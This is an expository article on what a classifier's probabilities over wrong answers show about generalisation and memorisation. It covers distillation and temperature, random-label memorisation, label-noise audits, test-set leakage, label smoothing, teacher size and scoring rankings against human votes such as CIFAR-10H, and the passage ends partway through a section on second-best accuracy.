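# What a model's probabilities over wrong answers reveal about what it has generalised

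## The claim that wrong answers show how a model generalises

A classifier is a computer model that assigns inputs to classes on a fixed list. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for every class, perhaps 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat" and a very small number for each of the rest. A language model does much the same when it writes, giving a probability to each of the many thousands of words and word fragments that could come next. Most users care only about the most probable answer. Since 2015, though, many researchers have read the probabilities on the wrong answers as a record of how the model generalises, meaning which patterns it learned across its training data and will apply to new examples.

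The claim has some appeal because nobody teaches a classifier to rank its wrong answers. A training photograph usually has a single label, and the label "dog" doesn't indicate whether "cat" should rank above "lorry". If the trained model still ranks "cat" above "lorry" for a photograph of a dog that was not in its training data, the ranking could come from features that dogs and cats share, but it could also come from mislabelled training examples or the network's random starting weights.

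### Logits, softmax and temperature

The last layer of a classifier produces a logit, a raw score, for each class. Logits can be any number, negative ones included, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wrote the formula with one adjustable number in it, the temperature T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

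The symbol zᵢ stands for the logit of class i and qᵢ for its probability, and the sum runs over all the classes. T is normally 1. To see what it does, divide the probability of one class by that of another. The sums cancel, which leaves

qᵢ / qₖ = exp((zᵢ − zₖ) / T)

At a given temperature T, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. Dividing the logits by a larger T shrinks the gap and pulls the ratio towards 1. The gap keeps its sign, so the order of the classes stays the same at every temperature.

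Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a handwritten 2. A good digit classifier is almost certain that the image is a 2, and might give a probability of 10⁻⁶ to "3" and 10⁻⁹ to "7". At temperature 1, the 3 is 1,000 times as probable as the 7. At temperature 20, the ratio falls to the twentieth root of 1,000, or about 1.4. The 3 is then about half as probable as the 2, and the 7 a little over a third as probable as the 2. For a 2 in different handwriting, the 7 may be more probable than the 3, and raising the temperature would preserve that order too.

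### The claim and its first illustrations

Hinton and colleagues wanted to transfer the knowledge in a large model, or in a group of models whose predictions they averaged, to a small model that takes little compute to run. They thought one obstacle was that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could have the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, including the probabilities of wrong answers. Training raises the probability of the right answer and, as a side effect, leaves the wrong ones with very unequal probabilities, even when all of them are tiny. They wrote that these relative probabilities "tell us a lot about how the cumbersome model tends to generalize". In their example, a model will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage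 truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

The BMW example is only an illustration. Later, the same paper gives something closer to a measurement, from an image classifier that Google had trained on 100 million pictures with 15,000 labels. Without looking at the true labels, Hinton and colleagues grouped labels that the model tended to give probability to on the same images. One group contained bridges, suspension bridges, viaducts and, less obviously, chimneys. Another contained a Toyota Corolla, two Opels and a Mazda.

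Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named this information "dark knowledge" in *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a 2014 talk. One slide shows the softened outputs for several training images of a 2. One of these images resembles a 1 and not much else, another resembles 0, 3, 7 and 8, and a third resembles 4 and 7. The ranking of wrong answers can differ between pictures of the same class, which is easy to miss in the BMW example, so it may hold information about the picture as well as the class.

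### Distillation and the MNIST experiments

The evidence for the claim came from distillation, which trains a small network, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The experimenter runs a teacher trained in the ordinary way over a set of examples, which need no labels, and records its full probability distribution for each one at a raised temperature. The student trains to match these distributions, called soft labels, with the same temperature in its own softmax, and returns to temperature 1 after training. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues added a second training objective with a lower weight, in which the student predicts the correct label at temperature 1. Raising the temperature T shrinks the gradients from the soft labels in proportion to 1/T², so they multiplied those gradients by T² to keep the two objectives in balance.

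The temperature is raised because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, weights each class by its target probability, so a class with a target of 10⁻⁶ hardly affects it. At very high temperatures the student in effect matches the teacher's logits directly, which is what Rich Caruana and his collaborators had done in earlier work on compressing models. But the teacher's own training barely constrains its most negative logits, and Hinton and colleagues warned that they "could be very noisy". The bottom of a ranking of wrong answers is therefore less reliable than the top. Hinton and colleagues treated it as an empirical question whether the noise in these logits outweighs the useful information. With at least 300 units in each of the student's two hidden layers, every temperature above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which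 they took as a strong hint that ignoring the most negative logits can help.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and on images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74 errors, which closes about nine tenths of the gap. The small network never saw a shifted image, so what the teacher had learned from the shifts must have reached it through the soft labels.

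Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training images, though the teacher had trained on 3s. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it still got about 87% of the 3s right. Most of the errors occurred because the bias, a number that the network adds to the logit for "3", was much too low. Raising it by 3.5 cut the errors to 109, with 14 on 3s, so the student then got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The correction could not have taught the student what a 3 looks like, because it changed only one number. *Subclass Distillation* (2020) explains that the student learned this from the probability of "3" in the soft labels of other digits. A student trained only on images of 7s and 8s had a test error rate of 47.3%, which fell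 to 13.2% after a similar correction.

The effect seen with digits also appeared in speech recognition. A model trained on all the available data classified 58.9% of short test segments correctly. When trained on 3% of the data, the same kind of model reached 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft labels from the first model.

These results are strong evidence that soft labels carry much information that single labels lack, but they do not establish that the order of the wrong answers is what helps. Soft labels also keep a student from becoming overconfident, and later researchers have tried to separate the two effects. Transfer can succeed even when the outputs have no meaning. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied students that learn MNIST from teacher outputs tied to no class, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) cites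 over 50% test accuracy from three such outputs. This kind of transfer requires the student and teacher to have the same starting weights. Hinton's two networks differed in size, so it cannot account for the 74 errors.

Distillation on probabilities is still in use. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) applies it to language models, with a temperature, over the whole vocabulary at every position in a text. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), however, recent industrial language models learn mostly from text that a teacher model generated, which leaves out the wrong-answer probabilities. The paper still describes dark knowledge as relative similarities between classes.

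### Memorisation

A model can also get its training examples right without having found any pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so there was no relation between picture and label to learn. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, but 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training, and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of the test images right.

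The experiments also included training sets with true labels on some pictures and random labels on others. The networks fitted every training label in every mixture, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So one network can learn the pattern that remains in the true labels and also memorise the random ones. Real datasets contain some wrong labels, so a model trained on them may well do both.

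This is the sense of "memorisation" that matters for wrong answers: fitting the label of a training example without a pattern that carries over to new examples. Generalisation is correct behaviour on new examples that comes from a pattern shared across the training data. The literature is less tidy. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, list six definitions of memorisation in use, one of which is simply zero training error. For their own measurements they took a score from Vitaly Feldman:

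memorisation score = (accuracy on an example when it is in the training set) − (accuracy on it when it is left out)

Both accuracies are averages over many training runs. If a network gets a blurry photograph right every time when trained on it, and one time in five when trained without it, the photograph scores 0.8. A typical photograph that the network always gets right, whether or not it trained on it, scores 0, even though the network fits its label perfectly.

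For language models, memorisation and generalisation are harder to tell apart by looking at an answer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later produces the 31 digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. They define memorisation as information about a particular dataset and generalisation as information about the process that produced the data. Everything a model retains from random strings counts as memorisation. Using such strings, they measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels to measure capacity and got about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of models.

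Researchers still don't know why networks with this much room for memorisation generalise at all. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that the current explanations rest on a preference for "simple" models, and that no theorem ties this kind of simplicity to good performance on new data. Perfect accuracy on the training set therefore doesn't show whether a network has memorised or generalised, and it would be useful if its wrong answers did.

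### Three readings of the claim

"How the model tends to generalise" can mean several things, and people who repeat the phrase do not always distinguish them. On the similarity reading, the order of the wrong answers reflects real resemblance between classes. The carrot ranks far below the garbage truck because carrots are less like cars. On the generalisation reading, the order reflects what the model generalised rather than what it memorised. On the completeness reading, the probabilities show everything the model has learned.

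The similarity reading is the most common. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to detect images unlike anything in the training data. If a model classifies an image as a dog but gives low scores to wolf and coyote, the image is probably one of these. For a test photograph of an Afghan hound, an ordinary classifier with 200 classes ranked German shepherd second, followed by llama, golden retriever and poodle, and put strawberry, pomegranate and dragonfly near the bottom. Apart from llama, that is roughly the order a person would give. But for a photograph of a bee, the same classifier ranked Yorkshire terrier second and guinea pig third, and had no other insect in its top five.

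Wrong-answer probabilities look more orderly when averaged over many images, though the groupings don't always follow biological categories. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 groups the animals together, but also groups birds with airplanes. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared a teacher's average wrong-answer probabilities with the actual mistakes of a network trained without a teacher, and found that the two were similar. This makes it less likely that the averages are an accident of one network's starting weights. But two networks can pick up the same quirk from the same photographs, so the similarity doesn't show that the classes really resemble each other. Checking that requires a standard from outside the model, such as human judgements.

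Birds and airplanes also show how the generalisation reading can be right when the similarity reading is wrong. Suppose the network relies on blue sky to recognise both. This counts as generalisation because sky is a pattern shared across the training data and carries over to new photographs, even though it has little to do with what birds and airplanes are.

The generalisation reading can also fail. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) found that soft labels from a teacher that had only memorised random labels still helped a student recover labels the student had never seen. The similarity reading could still hold even if ordinary data gave a similar result. A teacher might rank wolves next to huskies on every photograph, while smaller differences between its probabilities carried traces of particular memorised labels.

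The completeness reading comes from the slides, where Hinton and colleagues wrote that soft targets "contain almost all the knowledge", based on the 74 errors against 67. If knowledge is defined as the mapping from inputs to outputs, then the outputs on all possible inputs contain all of it by definition. But nobody can test all possible inputs, and the definition leaves out anything that the inner layers represent and the last layer discards. The reading could still be true of a network that had learned only random labels, because its outputs on the training images would reproduce the full list of labels. Neither of the other readings would hold for that network.

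The claim can also fail when those conditions hold. A classifier with two classes has only one wrong answer for each input, so there are no wrong answers to rank. *Subclass Distillation* reports an experiment in which the two classes were the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9, and the teacher had to split each class into five subclasses of its own. A student trained on ordinary labels had an error rate of 1.57%. Ordinary distillation reduced this to 1.23%, and distillation on the subclasses reduced it to 0.93%. The teacher had found distinctions within each class that helped the student, and a single probability for "0 to 4" cannot represent them.

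## Preparing the held-out examples and the probabilities

Testing the claim requires examples that the model did not see in training and, for each one, the model's logits for all the classes. Some of the choices made in collecting these can decide the outcome. For instance, a held-out set full of near copies of training images partly measures memorisation. The training recipe also matters, because some common recipes push all the wrong answers towards the same probability.

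### Why training examples will not do

Once a network has fitted a wrong label on a training example, its output gives little sign that the label is wrong. This is a drawback of using training examples, though they are plentiful, already labelled, and often used for distillation.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how much of the sign disappears. They took image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 and other datasets that contained wrong labels. Some of these labels were human annotators' mistakes, and others came from random changes. Training ran for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set, well past the point where test accuracy peaks. They saved each network at several stages, drew 5,000 training examples and counted how often the network's prediction differed from the label. If a network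 has learned the general pattern but not yet the mistakes, this rate should be close to the share of wrong labels.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for one of the networks, a small vision transformer, averaged over five runs. All figures are percentages of the 5,000 examples. The last column is a gradient-based estimate, explained below.

| Labels | Actually wrong | Prediction differs from label, 2 epochs | Prediction differs from label, 40 epochs | Gradient estimate, 40 epochs |
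|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Human, mildest set | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Human, middle set | 16.5 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 11.8 |
| Random changes, lighter | 20.3 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| Human, noisiest set | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 28.9 |
| Random changes, heavier | 58.4 | 61.0 | 1.9 | 54.8 |

After two epochs, the count is within 2.6 percentage points of the true noise rate for every set of labels. After 40 epochs, it has fallen to between 0.0 and 1.9%, although the true rates range from 8 to 58%.

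When a model has fitted a wrong label, the rest of its ranking may also be unreliable, so a cat labelled "dog" may not have "cat" in second place. Li and colleagues looked at the features that the last layer receives and identified, for each mislabelled example, the nearest class other than its label. This was the true class for only 0 to 8% of the mislabelled examples, and on CIFAR-10 the rate was always below chance. Fitting the wrong label apparently moves an example away from its true class. Distance between features does not exactly match the order of the logits, but the last layer computes the logits from these features, so their order is suspect too.

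The information had not left the network altogether, and the last column of the table shows that gradients can recover much of it. The gradient of an example's loss lists how strongly the loss responds to each of the network's parameters. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the label's probability p_y, the gradient has the form

∇loss = −(1 − p_y) · ∇(z_y − Σ r_c z_c)

Here z_y is the logit of the label, the sum runs over all the other classes, and the weight r_c is class c's share of the probability not assigned to the label. The weights are held constant when taking the gradient. As the network fits the label, p_y approaches 1 and the factor (1 − p_y) approaches 0. The loss and the size of the gradient then become tiny for both right and wrong labels, so methods that rely on them stop working. But the factor shrinks every entry of the gradient equally, so it cancels when Li and colleagues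 divide the absolute value of each entry by the sum of the absolute values. They call the result the gradient allocation, and it gives each parameter's share of the response.

This allocation depends on both the picture and the label. A cat labelled "dog" activates the network as other cats do, but the error signal that travels back through the network is the one for "dog", so its allocation resembles neither those of correctly labelled dogs nor those of correctly labelled cats. Changing the label to "cat" makes both parts match the cats. The label-swap audit uses this as a test. It first averages the allocations of all examples with the same label. For each example, it then finds the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, and recomputes the allocation with that class as the label. The audit flags the example if it fits the new class better than it fitted the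 old one. This requires no clean labels and no threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the number of examples the audit flagged was 54 to 96% of the number actually mislabelled, and at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong. The audit uses parameters from the last four blocks of the network. When Li and colleagues restricted it to the final features and the output probabilities, it scored 0.957 after two epochs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of wrong labels from right ones. After full training, this version scored 0.654, while the version that uses the four blocks scored 0.958.

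The audit is less reliable when the errors are subtle or the data are text. In a 100-class dataset with human labels, it caught 54% of the errors between unrelated classes and 28% of those between related ones, such as two kinds of tree. On text, the average separation score was 0.723. For one language model and dataset with 38.8% wrong labels, estimates of that share from five training runs ranged from 2.3% to 46.7%. The audit also detects wrong labels without ranking the wrong answers, so it cannot replace a held-out set.

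Held-out examples recover the lost signal more simply. Li and colleagues also trained networks on three quarters of the data and compared their predictions with the noisy labels on the remaining quarter. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate was only 0.6 to 3.9 points above the training set's noise rate. Changing the balance of classes in the held-out set moved the result by at most 1.2 points. But when they added grainy noise to the held-out images, the disagreement rate exceeded the noise rate by 13 to 19 points, even though the training labels had not changed. A held-out set should therefore come from the same source as the training data, unless the aim is to study the effect of a mismatch.

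### Duplicates and leaked examples

A test example isn't truly held out if the training set contains a copy of it. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 for duplicates. They used a small network to find the most similar training image for each test image, and an annotator inspected the closest pairs. About 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates, most of them in the training set. Few were exact copies, and usually the two images came from the same photograph but differed in colour, position or scale.

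ResNet-110, a standard network, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicated test images and 26.1% on the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but the networks' ranking hardly changed.

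Some newer datasets have far more leakage. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that 460 of the 1,600 test images in a public collection of brain-tumour scans had a near-duplicate in the training set. In a second collection, 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte identical to a training image.

Comparing whole files catches copies like those but misses many others. Benchmark builders often remove duplicates by file hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the file changes. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) studies datasets in which the bytes of each program are turned into a picture. Two Android apps that differ only in signing certificate and version number have different hashes, but they contain the same code and produce the same picture. In one dataset whose creators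 had removed duplicates by file hash, 14.9% of the test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. When Larson and Leach split seven datasets by image content instead, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of them and did not change significantly on the other two. The smaller size of the deduplicated training sets does not seem to explain the drop, because padding a training set with more copies of its own images did not improve accuracy.

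The remedy is to group near-duplicates before splitting the data and keep each group on one side of the split. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, finds near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little. An image joins a group if its fingerprint differs from that of the group's central image in at most 6 bits. Under a random split, 75% of the test images would have a member of their group in the training set. Splitting by group reduces this to zero by construction, but near-duplicates whose fingerprints differ too much to be grouped could still be split between training and test.

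Leakage doesn't always have much effect. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely affected the accuracy of large image models pretrained on other datasets, possibly because an image in a different dataset usually has a different kind of label, so remembering it helps less. Accuracy can also miss the effect of leakage, because a network could classify a copied image correctly whether or not it had memorised it, but rank the wrong answers differently in the two cases. The safest course is to remove the copies and report how many there were.

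### Errors only, or all examples

A researcher can study the wrong answers on every held-out example, after removing the correct class from the ranking, or only on the examples that the model gets wrong. On those examples, the model's most probable answer is a wrong one, usually with a sizeable probability, so the researcher doesn't have to interpret differences between tiny numbers.

Keeping only the examples the model gets wrong also removes most of the ordinary duplicates. Barz and Denzler found that 891 CIFAR-100 test images, nearly 9% of the test set, have a copy in the training set. ResNet-110 gets 2.9% of these wrong, or about 26 images, which is only 1% of its roughly 2,600 errors.

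This works only when the two copies have the same label. In ImageNet they usually don't, at least when the images are identical. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found 789 validation images with an identical copy in the training set, and in 778 cases the copy had a different label. The network ResNet-50 got 29% of these 778 images right, compared with 80% of the whole validation set. They make up 1.6% of the validation images but about 5.6% of the network's errors. In many cases the network was presumably repeating the label it had memorised from the copy. A researcher who didn't know about the copies might mistake such an answer for a sensible confusion, because a picture that people have given two different labels may well fit both. For the same reason, the network would probably have got some of these images wrong without any copy, so memorisation doesn't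 account for the whole 5.6%.

A bigger difficulty with errors is that two models get different examples wrong. On the original CIFAR-100 test set, the weakest network that Barz and Denzler trained got 2,782 images wrong and the strongest got 1,705. The images that the stronger network gets wrong are likely to be harder on average. If many of them are ambiguous, with a second class that fits almost as well as the first, its mistakes will look more sensible than the weaker network's, even if both networks rank the classes in exactly the same way. Its mistakes could also look worse, if many of the images are mislabelled and the network's "error" is the right answer.

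Limiting the comparison to images that both models get wrong means that the test set changes with every pair of models. Scoring all the held-out images gives every model the same test set, but most of those images are easy, and on an easy image all the wrong answers together may have less than a thousandth of the probability. It seems best to report both scores, and to give the number of errors next to any score based on errors alone.

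### Order, probability and calibration

On those easy pictures, the order of the wrong classes becomes less trustworthy further down the ranking. Ordinary training pushes down a wrong class's logit with a gradient equal to that class's current probability. A class at 10⁻² is therefore pushed ten million times as hard as one at 10⁻⁹, which is why Hinton and colleagues warned about the lowest logits. Storing the probabilities can also lose the order, because a common 16-bit number format rounds 10⁻⁹ to zero and so leaves the lowest classes tied. Saving the logits instead avoids this.

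Higher up the ranking, the order of the classes is a safer basis for comparing models than the probabilities, because it does not depend on the temperature. Temperature does affect calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a network on CIFAR-100. At temperature 1, the network was overconfident and the gap was 0.150. Raising the temperature to 1.9 reduced the gap to 0.021 without changing the order of the classes in any ranking.

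Good calibration is not evidence that a network ranks the wrong answers well, because the usual measure of calibration uses only the most probable answer. A network can be right as often as its confidence implies and still give "lorry" a higher probability than "cat" for every image of a dog.

Order also has a weakness, because it can change with temperature once probabilities are averaged over images. For example, a classifier with three classes might see two photographs of dogs. On the first it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 and "lorry" 0.001. On the second it gives "cat" 0.00001 and "lorry" 0.01. The averages are about 0.05 for "cat" and 0.0055 for "lorry", so cats seem much more like dogs than lorries do. At temperature 10, the same logits give averages of roughly 0.26 for "cat" and 0.27 for "lorry", which reverses the order. This happens because a few images with high probabilities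 dominate the average at a low temperature, while all images have a similar influence at a high one. Charts of the average similarity between classes are common in the literature on dark knowledge, and their order can depend on a temperature that the reader may overlook.

### Label smoothing

Two networks with the same accuracy can have very different wrong-answer probabilities if they were trained differently. The best-known example is label smoothing, which replaces the single correct label with a mixture in which the correct class has a target probability of (1 − α) + α/K and each wrong class has α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is a small number such as 0.1. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. This discourages overconfidence and often improves accuracy a little, but it also trains the network to give all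 wrong answers equal probability.

Müller and colleagues saw the consequences when they tried to repeat Hinton's MNIST experiment. The original teacher and student, trained without label smoothing, had error rates of 0.67% and 0.74%. With label smoothing, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. This is an old result on an easy dataset, and the new teacher used label smoothing in place of dropout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

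They gave a geometric explanation. The last layer has a set of weights for each class, which works as a template, and a class's logit is high when the image's features lie close to its template. Ordinary training favours a large gap between the correct logit and the rest, but lets the wrong logits differ from one another. Label smoothing also favours equal logits for all the wrong classes, which draws the features close to the correct template and equally far from all the others.

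When Müller and colleagues plotted three classes at a time, ordinary training gave broad clouds of points, and label smoothing gave tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. One plot showed two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. In a broad cloud, one poodle may lie nearer to the tench than another does, and the wrong-answer probabilities reflect the difference. This difference disappears in a tight cluster, where all poodles are about equally far from the tench. An estimate of how much the logits reveal about individual images was consistent with this loss. It rose early in training and then declined, especially with label smoothing, until the logits revealed little more than the class.

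That estimate used training images, because a student learns from those. The loss may be smaller for held-out images. In the CIFAR-100 plots, a cluster that was very tight on the training images spread towards the centre on the validation images. A network with label smoothing may therefore rank the wrong answers better on new images than on its training images.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they averaged the output probabilities over the images in the class, and found that label smoothing flattened the averages but preserved the relations between classes. They argued that the lost information mostly concerns classes that are easy to tell apart, such as poodles and tench, where a student hardly needs it, and that similar classes, such as the two breeds of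 poodle, end up further apart, which makes them easier to learn. Their students were slightly more accurate with smoothed teachers. A small student reached 71.8% instead of 71.4% on ImageNet, and 78.4% instead of 77.1% on a dataset of bird species. On the bird dataset, the smoothed teacher was itself 1.6 points more accurate, which might account for the student's gain.

The two groups may both be right about the probabilities. The average output over all poodles can keep its shape while the differences between individual poodles shrink. Shen and colleagues found that outputs varied slightly less within a class with label smoothing in every network they compared. In one network, the measure of variation fell from 0.322 to 0.309. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, had a larger effect on the same network, lowering the measure to 0.300. Other parts of a training recipe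 can therefore also reduce the differences between outputs for individual pictures.

A year later, in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the two sides by proposing that the answer depends on the distillation temperature. On ImageNet at temperature 1, a small student scored 71.6% with the smoothed teacher and 71.5% with the other. At temperature 2, the smoothed teacher's student scored only 68.4%, while the other student scored 71.3%. They argue that a higher temperature mainly raises the probabilities of similar classes, so the student learns to place the two breeds of poodle close together again and loses the extra separation that label smoothing had given the teacher.

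This fits the MNIST result well, because the student there matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to a very high temperature. It fits other results less well. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues used smoothed teachers at temperature 1, and the students were still no better than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues used a larger student on ImageNet, the smoothed teacher was ahead at temperature 1, marginally behind at 2 and ahead again at 3. Temperature probably explains only part of the disagreement.

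A test of held-out rankings depends on how much of the difference between pictures remains in the logits, not on the distillation temperature. Student accuracy measures this only indirectly. If a model trained with label smoothing scores worse on the test than one trained without it, the training recipe is the first thing to suspect. The lower score alone doesn't show that the model has learned poorer patterns, because label smoothing can improve accuracy on new images while evening out the probabilities of the wrong answers.

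### Larger models

Teacher size can have a similar effect without any change to the labels. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024; not the Li and Fan of the label-swap audit) found that larger teachers give flatter wrong-answer probabilities, in much the same order as smaller ones. For selected groups of related classes in CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of these probabilities fell from 0.025 in a small network to 0.008 in a large one. The proposed reason resembles the geometry of label smoothing, in that a larger network gathers the images of a class more tightly and moves the classes further apart, which leaves less room for the wrong logits to differ.

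The evidence that the order stays the same is good, but it somewhat overstates the agreement. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between networks of different sizes was almost always above 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues computed this on training images and included the correct class in the ranking. Nearly all the networks put that class first on nearly every training image, so part of the agreement is automatic. If two networks agree on first place, a correlation of 0.85 over all ten classes corresponds to about 0.79 over the nine wrong ones, which is still high. The networks agreed less on a dataset with 200 species of bird, where the smaller and the larger network had the same three classes at the top for only 21.6% of the training images. One of those three would normally be the correct class.

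This flatness can make larger teachers less useful to their students. Across twelve combinations of dataset and student, students of the larger teachers averaged 61.6% accuracy and students of the smaller teachers averaged 62.5%, even though the larger teachers are generally more accurate. Li and colleagues then chose a temperature for each image that spread out the larger teacher's wrong-answer probabilities as far as possible, with a slightly higher temperature for the correct class. The average for the larger teachers' students rose to 64.0%. This adjustment cannot change the order of the wrong answers, so the larger teachers must already have ranked them usefully, but with probabilities too flat for the students to learn the ranking. Comparing raw probabilities would have made the larger models look less informative than they were.

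### What to record before testing

Some of these details are hard to reconstruct later, so it is worth writing them down before running a test:

- The model's size, its pretraining data, and the epoch at which training stopped.
- Its accuracy on the training labels as given, wrong ones included. If this is close to 100%, its output on training examples is no guide to which labels are right.
- Any use of label smoothing (with the value of α), distillation, dropout, CutMix or other changes to the training images and labels.
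- The source of the held-out examples, the method used to find near-duplicates, and how many turned up. For copies that stay in the test set, note whether the labels agree.
- The raw logits for every class, in at least 32-bit precision, and any temperature applied afterwards.
- A list of the examples scored and of the model's errors among them, so that someone else can test a second model on the same items.

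## Scoring the order of the wrong labels

Researchers can use saved logits to rank the wrong labels for each held-out picture, but they need a reference to score that ranking against. The usual references are the votes of people who labelled the same pictures, a tree of classes such as a biological taxonomy, and the output of another model. For exam questions, researchers can also build measures from the wrong options that students choose.

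### CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10H is the main set of human votes. To collect it, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*) asked 2,571 people to sort pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set into its ten classes. Each person labelled 200 pictures, 20 from each class, and occasionally got an obvious picture as an attention check. Excluding the 14 people who failed too many checks left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per picture. A picture's human soft label is the share of the votes that went to each class. The pictures are held-out examples for any network trained on the standard training set, except for the few per cent that have a duplicate there.

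The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about them more than about sharper ones, but most votes still go to a single label. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that voters were unanimous on 35.7% of the pictures. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, reported that about 77% had votes on only two labels, which must include the unanimous pictures because the two figures add up to more than 100%. That leaves about 23% of the pictures with votes on three or more labels.

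Some of the rare votes are probably misclicks. If people clicked the wrong label once in a hundred pictures, about 40% of the pictures would have at least one misclick among their 51 votes. Peterson and colleagues found most of the disagreement in roughly 30% of the pictures. A score on those pictures is easier to trust than one that depends on single votes.

Counting votes can also hide doubt. As Collins and colleagues point out, if every voter is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, all the votes go to the first. To build an alternative set, CIFAR-10S, they asked 248 people for the most probable label, a second one if they had one, a probability for each, and any labels they considered definitely wrong. About six people per picture were enough to give soft labels broadly similar to those in CIFAR-10H. For some pictures of cars, the new labels also put some probability on "truck"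 that the vote counts had missed. But each answer takes longer to give, and CIFAR-10S covers only 1,000 pictures, most of them chosen because the original voters disagreed.

### An example

Suppose that fifty people label a picture of a cat, and that three models give it these probabilities:

| Label | Human votes | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
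| Dog | 7 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |
| Deer | 2 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| Frog | 1 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.00002 |

All three models classify the picture correctly. A and B are equally confident in the right label, but B assigns A's wrong-label probabilities in reverse order. C is far more confident than A, with the same proportions among the wrong labels as A.

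### Second-best accuracy

Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to its maximum. Peterson and colleagues therefore introduced second-best accuracy, which they expected to leave more room for improvement:

second-best accuracy = (pictures on which the model's second label is also people's second choice) / (pictures scored)

Models A and C pass on the cat picture because their second label is "dog", and model B fails. The measure needs only the top two labels from each side, but it ignores everything below them and gives a narrow miss the same score as an absurd one.

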